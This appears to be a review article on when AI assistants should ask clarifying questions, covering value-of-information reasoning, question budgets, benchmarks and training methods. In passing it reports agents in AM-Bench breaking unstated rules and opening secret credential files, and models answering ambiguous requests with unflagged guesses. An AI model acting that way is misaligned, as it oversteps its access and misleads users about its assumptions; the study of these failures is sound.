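The researchers also measured how much attention the questions took from the user. Each question counts as 1 unit, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable, as when an agent asks a shopper for a price that is on the product page. A language model assigns the two additions. To check the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, they found the conversation with the higher total more tiring 75% of the time. Nearly all of this agreement came from avoidable questions.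 The length of the questions predicted the annotators' judgements little better than chance.

Across eight models, agents without a budget asked an average of 2.8 questions per task. Budgets of one, two and three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, and the agents kept between 86% and 94% of their task score. Agents that asked nothing already earned much of that score, so these percentages overstate how much of the benefit of asking remained. The three budgets preserved 49%, 71% and 80% of what asking had added to the score.

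Whether that is a good trade depends on the user and the model. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a budget suits people who would give up more than about two points of task score, out of 100, to avoid one unit of demand on their attention. On telecom support tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra asked an average of 1.6 questions and scored 31.9 points higher than it did without asking, while the older GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points. At one illustrative weighting of attention against score, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

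Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%. An adaptation of the method from Dong and colleagues did not reduce it at all, but this is weak evidence against value of information. The adaptation estimated how much a question would reveal about the user's needs (its information gain), not how much the user's reply would improve the outcome. These can differ because, as the table showed, the same uncertainty can justify very different costs. Some training methods also use information gain as a reward.

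A limit on questions doesn't help an agent choose which ones to ask. Zhang and colleagues added a review step in which the model checks each proposed question against a record of what the user has said and what the agent has looked up, then approves, replaces or blocks it. This reduced the demand on users' attention by a further 13% with little loss of score, but reviewing without the record made the agents' questions worse. A limit also doesn't help when agents ask too little. In a shopping task, each simulated customer held back about seven requirements, and agents with no limit on questions learned only 31% of them.

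A fixed limit on questions is therefore a rough substitute for the full calculation. It protects users from an agent that misjudges which questions are worth asking. But a limit of one would stop an assistant from asking both where the tenant lives and whether they want to stay, even if the tenant could lose the flat over a wrong letter.

### Several tasks, one person

People increasingly run several agents at once, and a question from one can delay an answer to another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager whose agents each handle a separate purchase and each lack one requirement, such as the latest acceptable delivery date. In each period, an agent can search old records for the requirement, do work that doesn't depend on it, or send the manager a question. The manager is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. Delays, searches,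 questions and answers all have a cost, and the aim is to keep the total low.

In the model, an agent with other work to do can do better by asking sooner, because it can send its question and keep working until the reply comes. An agent with nothing else to do may as well check the records first. In one of the paper's examples, adding one unit of work raises from 50% to 75% the chance that the manager has to answer, even though the agent is following the optimal plan. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's attention.

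The best order for answering questions also depends on which other questions are waiting. Suppose purchase A is urgent, but its agent can probably find the missing requirement in the records. Purchase B is less urgent, and its requirement probably isn't in the records. If only these two are waiting, the manager should answer A first, for a total expected cost of 6.10 rather than 6.14. If purchase C is also waiting, and it is even less urgent but only the manager can resolve it, then answering B first is better, at 7.36 rather than 7.65, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for C. No score calculated for each task separately can produce the right order in both cases.

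Wang and colleagues therefore calculate how much the tasks in each pair delay each other and charge agents for that delay. If two agents have nothing left to do but wait for a manager who is available half the time, the one that goes second waits two extra periods on average. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this policy came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task and 29% less than searching once and then asking.

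The policy also worked when real language models chose suppliers. When searches were expensive, it cost 11% less on average than a policy that ignored the queue if the manager was rarely available, and the same if the manager was always available. The 11% figure comes from only ten cases and varied widely between them. The model's agents also never act on a guess and fix the result later, which is the option that matters most for chatbots.

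### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation depends on accurate probabilities. If the assistant is 95% sure of the tenant's goal when it should be 70% sure, it will value the question at 0.4 instead of 2.4. Because asking costs 1, it will skip a question that would have left the tenant 1.4 better off. Dong and colleagues found that models' probabilities were less reliable for medical diagnosis, where mistakes matter more, than for guessing animals. The assistant also assigns no probability to a meaning it hasn't thought of, so the calculation omits the benefit of a question that would reveal that meaning.

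Models also have trouble distinguishing facts that matter from facts that don't. In Ask2Decide, Tang and colleagues used optimisation software to calculate the value of each missing fact, and paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that didn't. The four models they tested uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. A fact's value can also depend on what else the assistant knows. In a shared-ride planning task, a 25-minute limit on journeys made no difference to an agent that had only the records, but it did once the agent knew the other missing facts. Dong and colleagues' method and REVOIR both look one question ahead, so they can miss a question that would help only in combination with another.

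The cost of a question varies between people, and the assistant usually doesn't know it. A question worth 2.4 points might cost only 1 for a tenant who types easily, so asking leaves that tenant 1.4 better off. The same question might cost 3 for a tenant writing in a second language on a phone, and asking would do more harm than good. A policy that assumes an average cost of 2 would ask both tenants. LookOut dealt with this by letting users choose their own settings, although few people could say how many points of answer quality a question is worth to them. Some costs are not about effort. Dong and colleagues point out that questions may draw out sensitive information, such as medical symptoms.

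Some users can't answer. If one tenant in five replies "I'm not sure", the question in the worked example is worth 1.92 instead of 2.4. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this by having the simulated user dismiss a fifth of the requests for clarification, and REVOIR's answers were still about as good as its rivals' or better. Such replies waste the user's time, but the assistant can at least recognize them as uninformative.

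Wrong replies are more damaging. Suppose the tenant misunderstands the question and names the wrong goal 30% of the time. If the tenant replies "I want to leave", the two goals are now equally likely, so the assistant has no reason to abandon the letter about the heating. If the tenant replies "I want the heating fixed", the assistant writes the letter it would have written anyway. Asking therefore doesn't help, and an assistant that believes every reply would do worse by asking.

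These methods also assume that the user's wishes are already settled and only need to be discovered. Emanuel and Emanuel's patient had half-formed and conflicting wishes, and a tenant may not have decided whether to stay. The calculation has no term for how a question might help the tenant decide, or push the tenant towards whichever option it mentions first.

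## How often assistants ask, and what they are told to do

An assistant that followed the calculation would ask in some cases and answer directly in others. In practice, assistants ask anywhere from almost no questions to several per task, depending on the request, the model and the software around it.

### Factual questions

The lowest figures come from plain question answering. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a public collection of factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has several answers because different actresses took the part in 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most of the models correctly labelled roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when told to say whether each question was ambiguous. But when they simply had to answer, they almost always did so without asking for clarification.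 The two Claude models asked most often, on no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

The gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models did noticeably worse on the unambiguous questions, because they tended to call questions ambiguous whether or not they were. A model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones without recognising any ambiguity. Su and Cardie also sorted replies into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so a reply that named all three Annies would count as an answer. The models were old by late 2026. The newest was GPT-4.1, and the others included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

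When Su and Cardie supplied Wikipedia passages with each question, the models asked even less, which may still matter for current assistants because they often search before they answer. The models' average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the passages also seem to have made the questions look answerable. A page about the 1982 film contains an answer to "Who played Annie?" and may contain nothing to suggest that the person meant another version.

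In an earlier study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues had models take over one side of recorded human conversations, such as lessons and emotional support. The models' turns contained roughly three-quarters fewer signs of grounding, including clarifying questions and acknowledgements, than the people's. People also say "I see" out of politeness, so the human rate isn't necessarily the right target for models.

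Models ask more often when the missing information is obvious. For *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of 142 factual questions, one complete and one without the person or thing it was about. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Given the shortened questions in May 2026, five open-weight models asked for the missing information or declined to answer 33.7% of the time, with little difference between models. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Some of the shortened questions still pointed strongly to one answer, which helps explain how the models got so many right. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged the models from asking.

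Users in this test would have had little warning, because only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Words such as "I think" or "might" appeared in 27.3% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The strongest current models do better when the material they are given shows the alternatives. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, tested eleven models on records of Indian mutual funds. Each fund comes in two plans with different fees, so a question about its return can have two correct answers, such as 14.72% and 13.97% a year for one fund. When a question left open the plan or the way the person had invested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol pointed this out in every answer that counted towards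 the results. Five other models accounted for nearly all the cases where a model chose one option without saying so. The result for the top two models needs some caution, because the researchers also used them to read and classify the answers.

When the plan was unknown, most models listed both figures, which is arguably better than asking when there are only two. A count of clarifying questions wouldn't include these answers, so a low rate of asking isn't always a fault.

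The models had more trouble when they received a single figure with a vague label. When asked how much money had flowed into a category of funds, GPT-4.1 reported the change in the category's total assets, which was 2.9 times the correct number. It and two other older models asked the user a question in only 1 of 162 such answers. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 38 of 126 answers of this kind and mostly flagged the problem or asked, while four other models were wrong in between 99 and 113. Even a good current model can therefore miss a gap when nothing in its data draws attention to it.

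### Agents with work to do

A wrong guess can do more damage when the assistant is an agent that changes files or sends messages. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a shared folder. In each task, the goal, the context (for example, which file to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do) had been made unclear or removed. Five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, attempted each task with four harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent by giving it tools and managing what it sees. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent asked for information or permission.

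| What the instructions lacked | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Agents asked most when they didn't know what to produce and least when they didn't know what they were allowed to do. When the constraints were missing, they completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but every completed run broke a rule in the full instructions. Some agents opened files of secret credentials. This is a harsh test, since an agent has little reason to ask about a rule it has never seen. The 5.8% is more worrying, because in those runs the instructions mentioned restrictions but left their scope unclear.

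How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. They asked in 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw and in 3.0% with OpenClaw. Without NullClaw, which is an outlier, the models differed from one another more than the harnesses did. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done with an answer. Some agents also got stuck without asking. In one combination of model and harness, 112 runs with a missing goal ended with the task unfinished and no rule broken, and the agent had asked for help in only 55 of them.

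*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests web-search agents on DiscoBench, a set of 211 research tasks, mostly in Chinese, with an average of 2.2 gaps or errors each. A typical gap is a description that fits several people or products. Without a warning about ambiguity, the agents asked between 0.07 questions per task (Qwen3.6-Max) and 0.84 (Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro), with Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.58. Some agents may have gone wrong before they reached the later gaps, so the number of gaps only approximates the number of questions they should have asked. When the prompt warned of possible ambiguity, the agents asked between 0.42 and 1.40 questions per task. Average accuracy over the ten agents with usable results rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell slightly.

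Agents that searched and then asked got past the ambiguous points 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed straight away and 51.9% for those that kept searching and then guessed. The agents chose when to ask, so the comparison may partly reflect which gaps they found easy to handle, and the simulated user always had a useful clue to give. Still, the agents that kept searching before they guessed had often found several candidates, which was good evidence that the request was ambiguous.

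The agents noticed factual errors in a request more easily than other gaps, probably because a search turns up evidence that contradicts the error. This suggests that an agent helping the tenant has a fair chance of noticing if withholding rent is unlawful.

### Asking badly or too often

An assistant that rarely asks questions may still ask good ones. In DiscoBench, Qwen3.6-Max asked few questions, but 89.5% of them resolved the gap. MiniMax-M2.7 asked almost nine times as often, and 60.7% of its questions did. Encouraging Qwen3.6-Max to ask more would probably help, but MiniMax-M2.7 also needs to ask better questions.

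MT-InfoSeek, from *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests what models do when several facts are missing. The researchers built problems in logic, mathematics, biology and medicine for which they could work out exactly which facts the model needed, and tested models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the logic problems, models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated how many were missing more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model picked out the right pair in more than 40% of cases. Telling the models how many facts they needed helped only a little. When they could ask one question at a time, they often stopped asking too early.

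A poor first question did little harm if the model kept looking, but in the medical problems the order of the questions mattered. Whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next, and models that asked out of order reached the right conclusion less often, even when they eventually collected every fact. With a fixed number of questions, models also tended to learn more by spreading them over several turns than by asking them all at once. That counts against the earlier suggestion of combining questions to save the user effort. Combining them makes sense for the tenant, because the country doesn't affect what to ask about the lease, but it would work badly for a patient with pelvic pain. These were puzzles in which asking had no penalty, so we can't tell from them how many questions a real user would tolerate.

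*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle poor replies from users. Each of its 6,120 short conversations starts with an ambiguous request, and at every turn the model must choose between asking and answering. Some simulated users reply precisely, while others are vague, wander off topic, contradict themselves, get facts wrong or refuse to clarify. Luo and colleagues conclude that the ten models they tested ask too little, especially as a conversation goes on. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 77.7% of the time on the first turn and 55.9% on the third, which included only users whose replies had left the request unclear.

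Their results also show frequent over-asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 36.8% of the time after a precise reply, when it should have answered. When the user declined to clarify, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 14.5% of the time and otherwise asked another question. A small Qwen model asked too rarely. It answered after 96.6% of precise replies, but also after most vague ones.

GPT-4.1 asks much more often in some experiments than in others. It hardly ever asked when Su and Cardie gave it questions to answer. It usually asked on the first turn in ClarifyMT-Bench, where it had to choose between asking and answering. In Zhang and colleagues' work on interruption budgets, it asked 5.7 questions per telecom support task. A figure for how often a model asks is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the task and the instructions.

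This sensitivity makes it easy to overcorrect. Yadav and colleagues had a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, check whether the data measured what the user wanted to know before it answered. Its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but its plainly correct answers also fell, from 11 to none, and replies that asked the user a question rose from 1 to 33. When the data was labelled clearly enough that no question was needed, the model still asked one in 21 of 53 cases. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) also reports poor results from prompting alone. Models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Prompts can evidently change how often a model asks, but they are much less effective at teaching it to recognise when a question is needed.

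### What developers tell their models

The companies' written rules favour asking in some circumstances but don't set a target for how often. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The February 2025 revision puts stating assumptions first and then recommends asking "when appropriate". This lets the assistant answer while stating its assumptions, an option the earlier heading doesn't mention. Neither wording makes clear whether an assistant should ask in a case like the tenant's letter.

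The revised rule is also weak by design. thezvi lists it as a "guideline", and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that users and developers can override guidelines. A company that builds a product on an OpenAI model can therefore tell it never to ask questions, and so can a user. OpenAI places the aim of understanding users' goals under the heading "Seek the truth together", beside a warning against steering users with an agenda. Asking about a user's goal or belief doesn't conflict with that warning as long as the question isn't leading.

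In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also treats clarifying questions as a safeguard against pursuing the wrong objective. Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The assistant should work out which of its actions depend on a guess about what the user wants, and ask if appropriate. This is close to the idea of the value of information. The assistant can tidy icons into folders on a guess, because the user can easily move them back, but it should be much surer of what the user wants before it deletes anything.

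Anthropic's constitution gives similar guidance. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to ask for clarification when there is genuine ambiguity. In chat, this rule leans towards inferring rather than asking. Claude should infer that the tenant would like a polite letter, but whether the tenant wants repairs or a way out of the lease looks more like genuine ambiguity. The constitution doesn't say how plausible an interpretation has to be before Claude may act on it.

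It is hard to tell how closely models follow these documents. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of five models that Sadi and colleagues tested, asked or declined to answer on 31.7% of the incomplete questions, slightly less than the average. The five models rarely stated assumptions, despite OpenAI's guideline. The usual explanation is that training rewards direct answers, whatever the written rules recommend.

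### Products that ask by design

Some products don't leave the decision about whether to ask entirely to the model. When OpenAI added its deep research tool to ChatGPT in February 2025, the tool typically asked the user a few questions before starting a search that could take up to half an hour. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the programmer a multiple-choice question, and it has a planning mode in which it proposes changes before making them. In both products the question comes before the most time-consuming part of the work, so half a minute of the user's time can prevent, for example, half an hour of research on the wrong country's law.

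A rule that suits these products would be irritating in ordinary chat, where an answer takes seconds and the user is there to correct it. If someone asks for a birthday message, the assistant may as well write one and see what they think. An agent's mistakes are harder to correct, because each step builds on the last and some steps, such as sending an email, are irreversible. But an agent can also look up information that a chatbot would have to ask for. In one of Yadav and colleagues' tests, the answer depended on whether an investor lived in India, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked this up in the investor's profile without prompting.

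The other difference is whether anyone is there to reply. The first Model Spec told models to "support the different needs of interactive chat and programmatic use". In programmatic use, other software sends the request and processes the result. If software built to receive a finished letter gets "Which country do you live in?" instead, it may fail or pass the question on as though it were the letter. It is better for the assistant to state its assumption or report that it can't complete the task.

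Long tasks fall in between, because there is a user to ask, but they may be asleep or in a meeting. Askell and Carlsmith's constitution acknowledges that stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask and keep working in the meantime, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse, while taking special care before anything destructive. If the tenant asked an agent to handle the whole dispute, the agent could research the law and draft both letters while it waited to hear about the lease, but it should not send either letter until the tenant replied.

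## Why models answer first, and how they are trained to ask

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate sample replies to instructions (supervised fine-tuning). Next, in preference training, a rater reads a conversation up to the user's latest message and chooses between two or more replies. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of replies that raters chose.

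Suppose a rater has to choose between two replies to the tenant, a finished letter and the question "Which country do you live in?" The rater can't see the better letter that the question might have led to. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) speculates that raters in this position favour a complete answer based on a guess, and that models learn to guess as a result. This is plausible, partly because the rater isn't the tenant and loses nothing if the letter relies on the wrong country's law.

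### How well the explanation holds up

The most direct evidence comes from Shaikh and colleagues, who also found the shortage of grounding in models' replies. They trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, with supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and saved ten versions of it during each. Each version played the supporter in recorded emotional-support conversations, and the researchers checked whether it asked clarifying questions in the same places as people had. More supervised fine-tuning didn't change how closely the model matched people, but more preference training made the match worse (a correlation of −0.78). In UltraFeedback, the preference data they used, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

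These results are less conclusive than they look. The count covers every kind of question, including offers to do more work, and a language model, not people, chose the preferred replies in UltraFeedback. The correlation concerns where the model asked, not how often. Clarifying questions made up 0.5% of the model's turns after supervised fine-tuning and 0.9% after preference training, against 3.1% of people's turns, so most of the gap existed before preference training began.

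Imitation is another likely cause. Only 11.8% of the sample conversations that Shaikh and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning included a question from the assistant, so a model that copies them will mostly answer without asking. Developers may also prefer models that answer first, since some of their customers run software that can't reply to a question.

To test part of their explanation, Zhang, Knox and Choi used a reward model to choose between clarifying questions. The reward model, a program that predicts which reply raters would prefer, had learned from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Training on its choices helped one of three base models and made little difference to the other two. Judgements of single replies are evidently a poor guide to which question is best, but the test doesn't show that raters judging single replies prefer answers to questions.

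*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives one example, in which a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code with steps the user didn't request, and the other first asks about the user's preferences. A language model that scored each reply for immediate helpfulness preferred the code, which was wrong. One example doesn't prove much, and all of this evidence comes from small or old models, because the leading companies don't publish their preference data. Most likely, preference training reinforces a habit of answering first that models have already picked up.

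### Judging a question by where it leads

If raters can't see the next turn, developers can simulate it. Zhang, Knox and Choi did this with factual questions that have several accepted answers, like "Who played Annie?" They treated each accepted answer as belonging to a different user:

1. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each question, a second model plays every user in turn and gives the reply that fits the answer that user wants.
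3. The assistant answers each user.
4. Each question scores the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share it would have satisfied, and wins any tie.
5. Training makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring replies.

A model that names one of the three actresses satisfies a third of the users, but it can satisfy all of them by first asking which version they mean, provided it knows the casts.

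With Llama 3 as the base model, an assistant that always asked scored 36.5 out of 100 for giving users the answers they expected, up from 31.5 before this training. A model that always answered directly scored 24.8. A version trained to choose between asking and answering was bad at choosing. With Llama 2, its choices agreed with human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate.

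The simulated user in this work also knew the answer to the question, which a real user doesn't. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but hints may have got through. Asking raised Llama 3's score even on questions with only one answer, from 31.2 to 42.9. The researchers take this as a sign that asking helps models recall facts, though leaked hints would produce the same result.

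*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. The researchers used GPT-4 to write short biographies of 110 fictional people and an ideal answer for each person and task. A small model, which couldn't see the biography, then asked up to three questions of another model, which could see it and played the user. The researchers ran ten conversations for each person and task and kept the one after which the original small model assigned the ideal answer the highest probability. They trained the small model on its questions in that conversation and on its own final answer. After two rounds, GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers above the original's in 72% of cases. With two other models playing the user, the figure peaked at 65% and 62%. A version trained only on the questions lost the ability to answer.

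Some of the ideal answers are odd. The one for an astrophysicist with an upcoming interview mentions her love of sailing and the mysterious letters she has been receiving. A model trained towards answers like this may learn to ask about people's hobbies when it should ask about the job.

Wu and colleagues look further ahead. In CollabLLM, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal, and the training program simulates several ways in which the conversation might continue after each possible reply. The reward is an average over these continuations:

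Reward for a reply = average of (success at the task + engagement score − penalty for length)

A language model scores engagement from 0 to 1, and the length penalty can't exceed 1. Looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit at a reasonable cost. Rewards based on the immediate reply did worse, even when they included engagement and length.

The researchers compared a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B with the same model prompted to ask questions. The trained version's success rate was higher on coding problems (13.0% compared with 11.0%) and on hard mathematics problems (16.5% compared with 12.5%). These gains are small, though they look larger in the paper's average relative improvement of 18.5%. Engagement rose much more, but it was part of what the training rewarded. On a separate set of questions about short passages, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous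 questions and 28% of the clear ones. Before training, it had asked on 16% and 10%, so training also led it to ask many more unnecessary questions.

Wu and colleagues then tested CollabLLM with 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. CollabLLM users reported 17.6% more satisfaction than users of the original model and took 10.4% less time. They also took 15.6% less time than people using the model that had only been prompted to ask. One participant said that model "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM had a milder form of the same fault, since someone complained of having to repeat information. The study gives little evidence of whether people would put up with the questions outside an experiment, because everyone had to complete at least eight turns. Participants also rated the quality of their own documents.

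### Rewarding the question itself

Simulating whole conversations takes a lot of computation, and the final result doesn't reveal which question helped. Later methods reward each question directly. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for asking about things the user hasn't mentioned, rather than about unclear words in the request. It uses writing tasks that 266 professionals in 25 fields described in detail. The assistant sees the aim and the basic facts, but not the procedure an expert would follow or the requirements for the finished document. It can ask up to five questions, and a simulated expert replies from the hidden text. A question scores 1 if the reply would draw on any hidden sentence, and 0 otherwise.

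GPT-4o then wrote the document, and a language model checked it against the hidden requirements. The documents met 65% of the requirements when the trained model, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, asked the questions, compared with 50% when the same model asked without training and 51% when GPT-4o asked. Fine-tuning on invented sample conversations made both models slightly worse. The trained model's lead over the untrained one was larger in social science (0.83 versus 0.65) than in technology (0.53 versus 0.48).

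The reward is crude, because a vague question that touches one hidden sentence earns as much as a precise one, and there is no penalty for asking. For a teacher who wants a plan for a maths course, one of the trained model's questions is how to create "a flexible lesson-plan framework that adapts to real-time student engagement". A simulated expert can look for an answer in the hidden text, but a real teacher may have turned to the assistant to find that out. In 30 comparisons, three human judges preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and those of OpenAI's o3-mini 20% of the time. But they were judging how well the questions would inspire a brainstorming session, and they didn't have to answer them.

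Li and colleagues separate deciding whether to ask from choosing what to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer.

The reward for what to ask depends on how far the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it:

Reward for a question = 0.3 × (log probability with the reply − log probability without it)

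The model receives a reward of about 0.21 for a question if the reply raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.6, and no reward if the reply changes nothing. In one test, a user wanted a figure from a company's accounts, and the table gave values for both 2018 and 2019. A model that had only been prompted to ask said, "Could you provide more context?", got no useful information and gave a wrong total. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and got the right figure.

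The reward for deciding when to ask is based on human labels of which requests are ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear request. It gets no bonus for answering a clear request directly.

Li and colleagues trained four versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to find out what each reward contributes. They tested the versions on questions about financial tables and reports, and measured accuracy by how closely the words of each answer matched the correct one.

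| Rewards added | Accuracy | Accuracy after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| What to ask only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| When to ask only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The reward for when to ask accounts for most of the rise in asking, and the reward for what to ask makes the questions more useful. Without the reward for when to ask, the share of the model's questions that failed roughly doubled, often because the model answered its own question. Each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

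Unnecessary questions are a bigger problem than the table shows, because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. At that rate, the version with both rewards would ask about 14 useful questions and 22 unnecessary ones for every 100 requests. A version based on Google's Gemma 2 asked questions in response to 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, so the problem isn't inherent to the method. But neither reward accounts for the burden of a question, which the value-of-information rule would subtract.

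The model in the bottom row hardly ever asked, although it was rewarded at the end of the conversation and a simulated user was ready to reply. Short-sighted rewards, the usual explanation of why models answer first, therefore can't be the reason here. The model started training from a version that never asked, even though Li and colleagues had fine-tuned it on about 1,300 sample conversations that included clarification. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces, so a model that almost never asks has few chances to learn that asking earns more reward.

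### Working within the user's patience

None of these methods lets the user decide when to stop answering. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant with that limit in mind. They chose image generation because people's requests for pictures always leave things out, and because they could use existing descriptions that cover a photograph in great detail. Training works as follows:

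1. A language model breaks a description into separate details, such as the colour of a car, and hides between one and 15 of them. It turns the rest into a natural request.
2. The assistant asks one question for each hidden detail. A simulated user who knows the full description replies, but volunteers nothing extra.
3. The assistant writes its own description, and earns the share of hidden details that it got right.
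4. The program runs 32 conversations for each request and compares each reward with the group's average. A detail that the assistant could guess from the request appears in most of the descriptions, so it brings little advantage.

The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-8B with a user who answered everything and another with an impatient user who might stop answering. The chance that the impatient user answers at most *b* of *B* questions is (*b*/*B*)^1.5, so with nine questions, about one user in five stops after three or fewer.

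With a patient user, the original model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details, the version trained on patient users 78.2%, and the version trained on impatient users 76.4%. When the models couldn't ask questions, the original recovered 14.8% and the patient-trained version 13.6%, so nearly all the improvement came from the questions. Training on impatient users was meant to teach the model to ask the most valuable questions first, but even with an impatient test user, that version recovered 65.9% and the patient-trained one 69.1%. Both trained versions stopped asking too early when they could choose how many questions to ask.

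The team then ran a preregistered study, with plans recorded in advance, of 76 people. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. Everyone used both the original and the patient-trained model, over six rounds. With the trained model, they answered fewer questions per round, an average of 2.81 compared with 4.90, but got images closer to the photograph. From the first prompt's image to the final one, similarity to the photograph rose by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.0085 with the original, on a scale where identical images score 1. Nobody rated the images, so it is unclear whether people would notice the difference.

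The burden fell by some measures but not others. Rounds with the trained model took a little over seven minutes, down from nearly nine. But its questions were about 21 words longer, people's answers were about 17 words longer, and the whole exchange averaged 267 words, up from 195. The researchers suggest that people stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough. The long questions may also have tired them, and the researchers didn't ask them why they stopped.

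The reward is also the same for every hidden detail, although the program hides important details more often. With the tenant's letter, the assistant would earn as much credit for learning the landlord's name as for learning the country. When the researchers weighted the details by importance in scoring the results, the rankings didn't change. That may be true only for pictures, where no single detail matters as much as the country does to the tenant.

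### What simulated users leave out

All of these methods use language models to play the user during training, and several studies from 2026 suggest that the models do this badly. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 simulated users worked through the same customer-service benchmark. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback than people did, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that switching the model that played the user from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 changed the same agent's measured success rate by nearly nine percentage points.

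Errors in the simulated user's replies can also spoil the training. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o, their usual simulated user, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the trained assistant asked about 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%. In a check of eight cases, only one of the small simulator's replies matched what its user was supposed to want. When asked "Which expense?", it named research and development, though the user meant selling and administrative costs. A good question followed by a wrong reply gets little or no reward, so the assistant learns to ask less often. A 7-billion-parameter simulator got all eight cases right and worked almost as well as GPT-4o.

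Patience is harder to simulate than accuracy. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with records of real purchases and finds that the simulators fail to show declining interest in the particular people who actually lose interest. Making every simulated user a little less agreeable wouldn't solve this. Even the impatient simulated user in the study by Pranav M R and colleagues stops at a point fixed in advance, regardless of how good the questions are, whereas the people in that study stopped sooner with one assistant than with the other.

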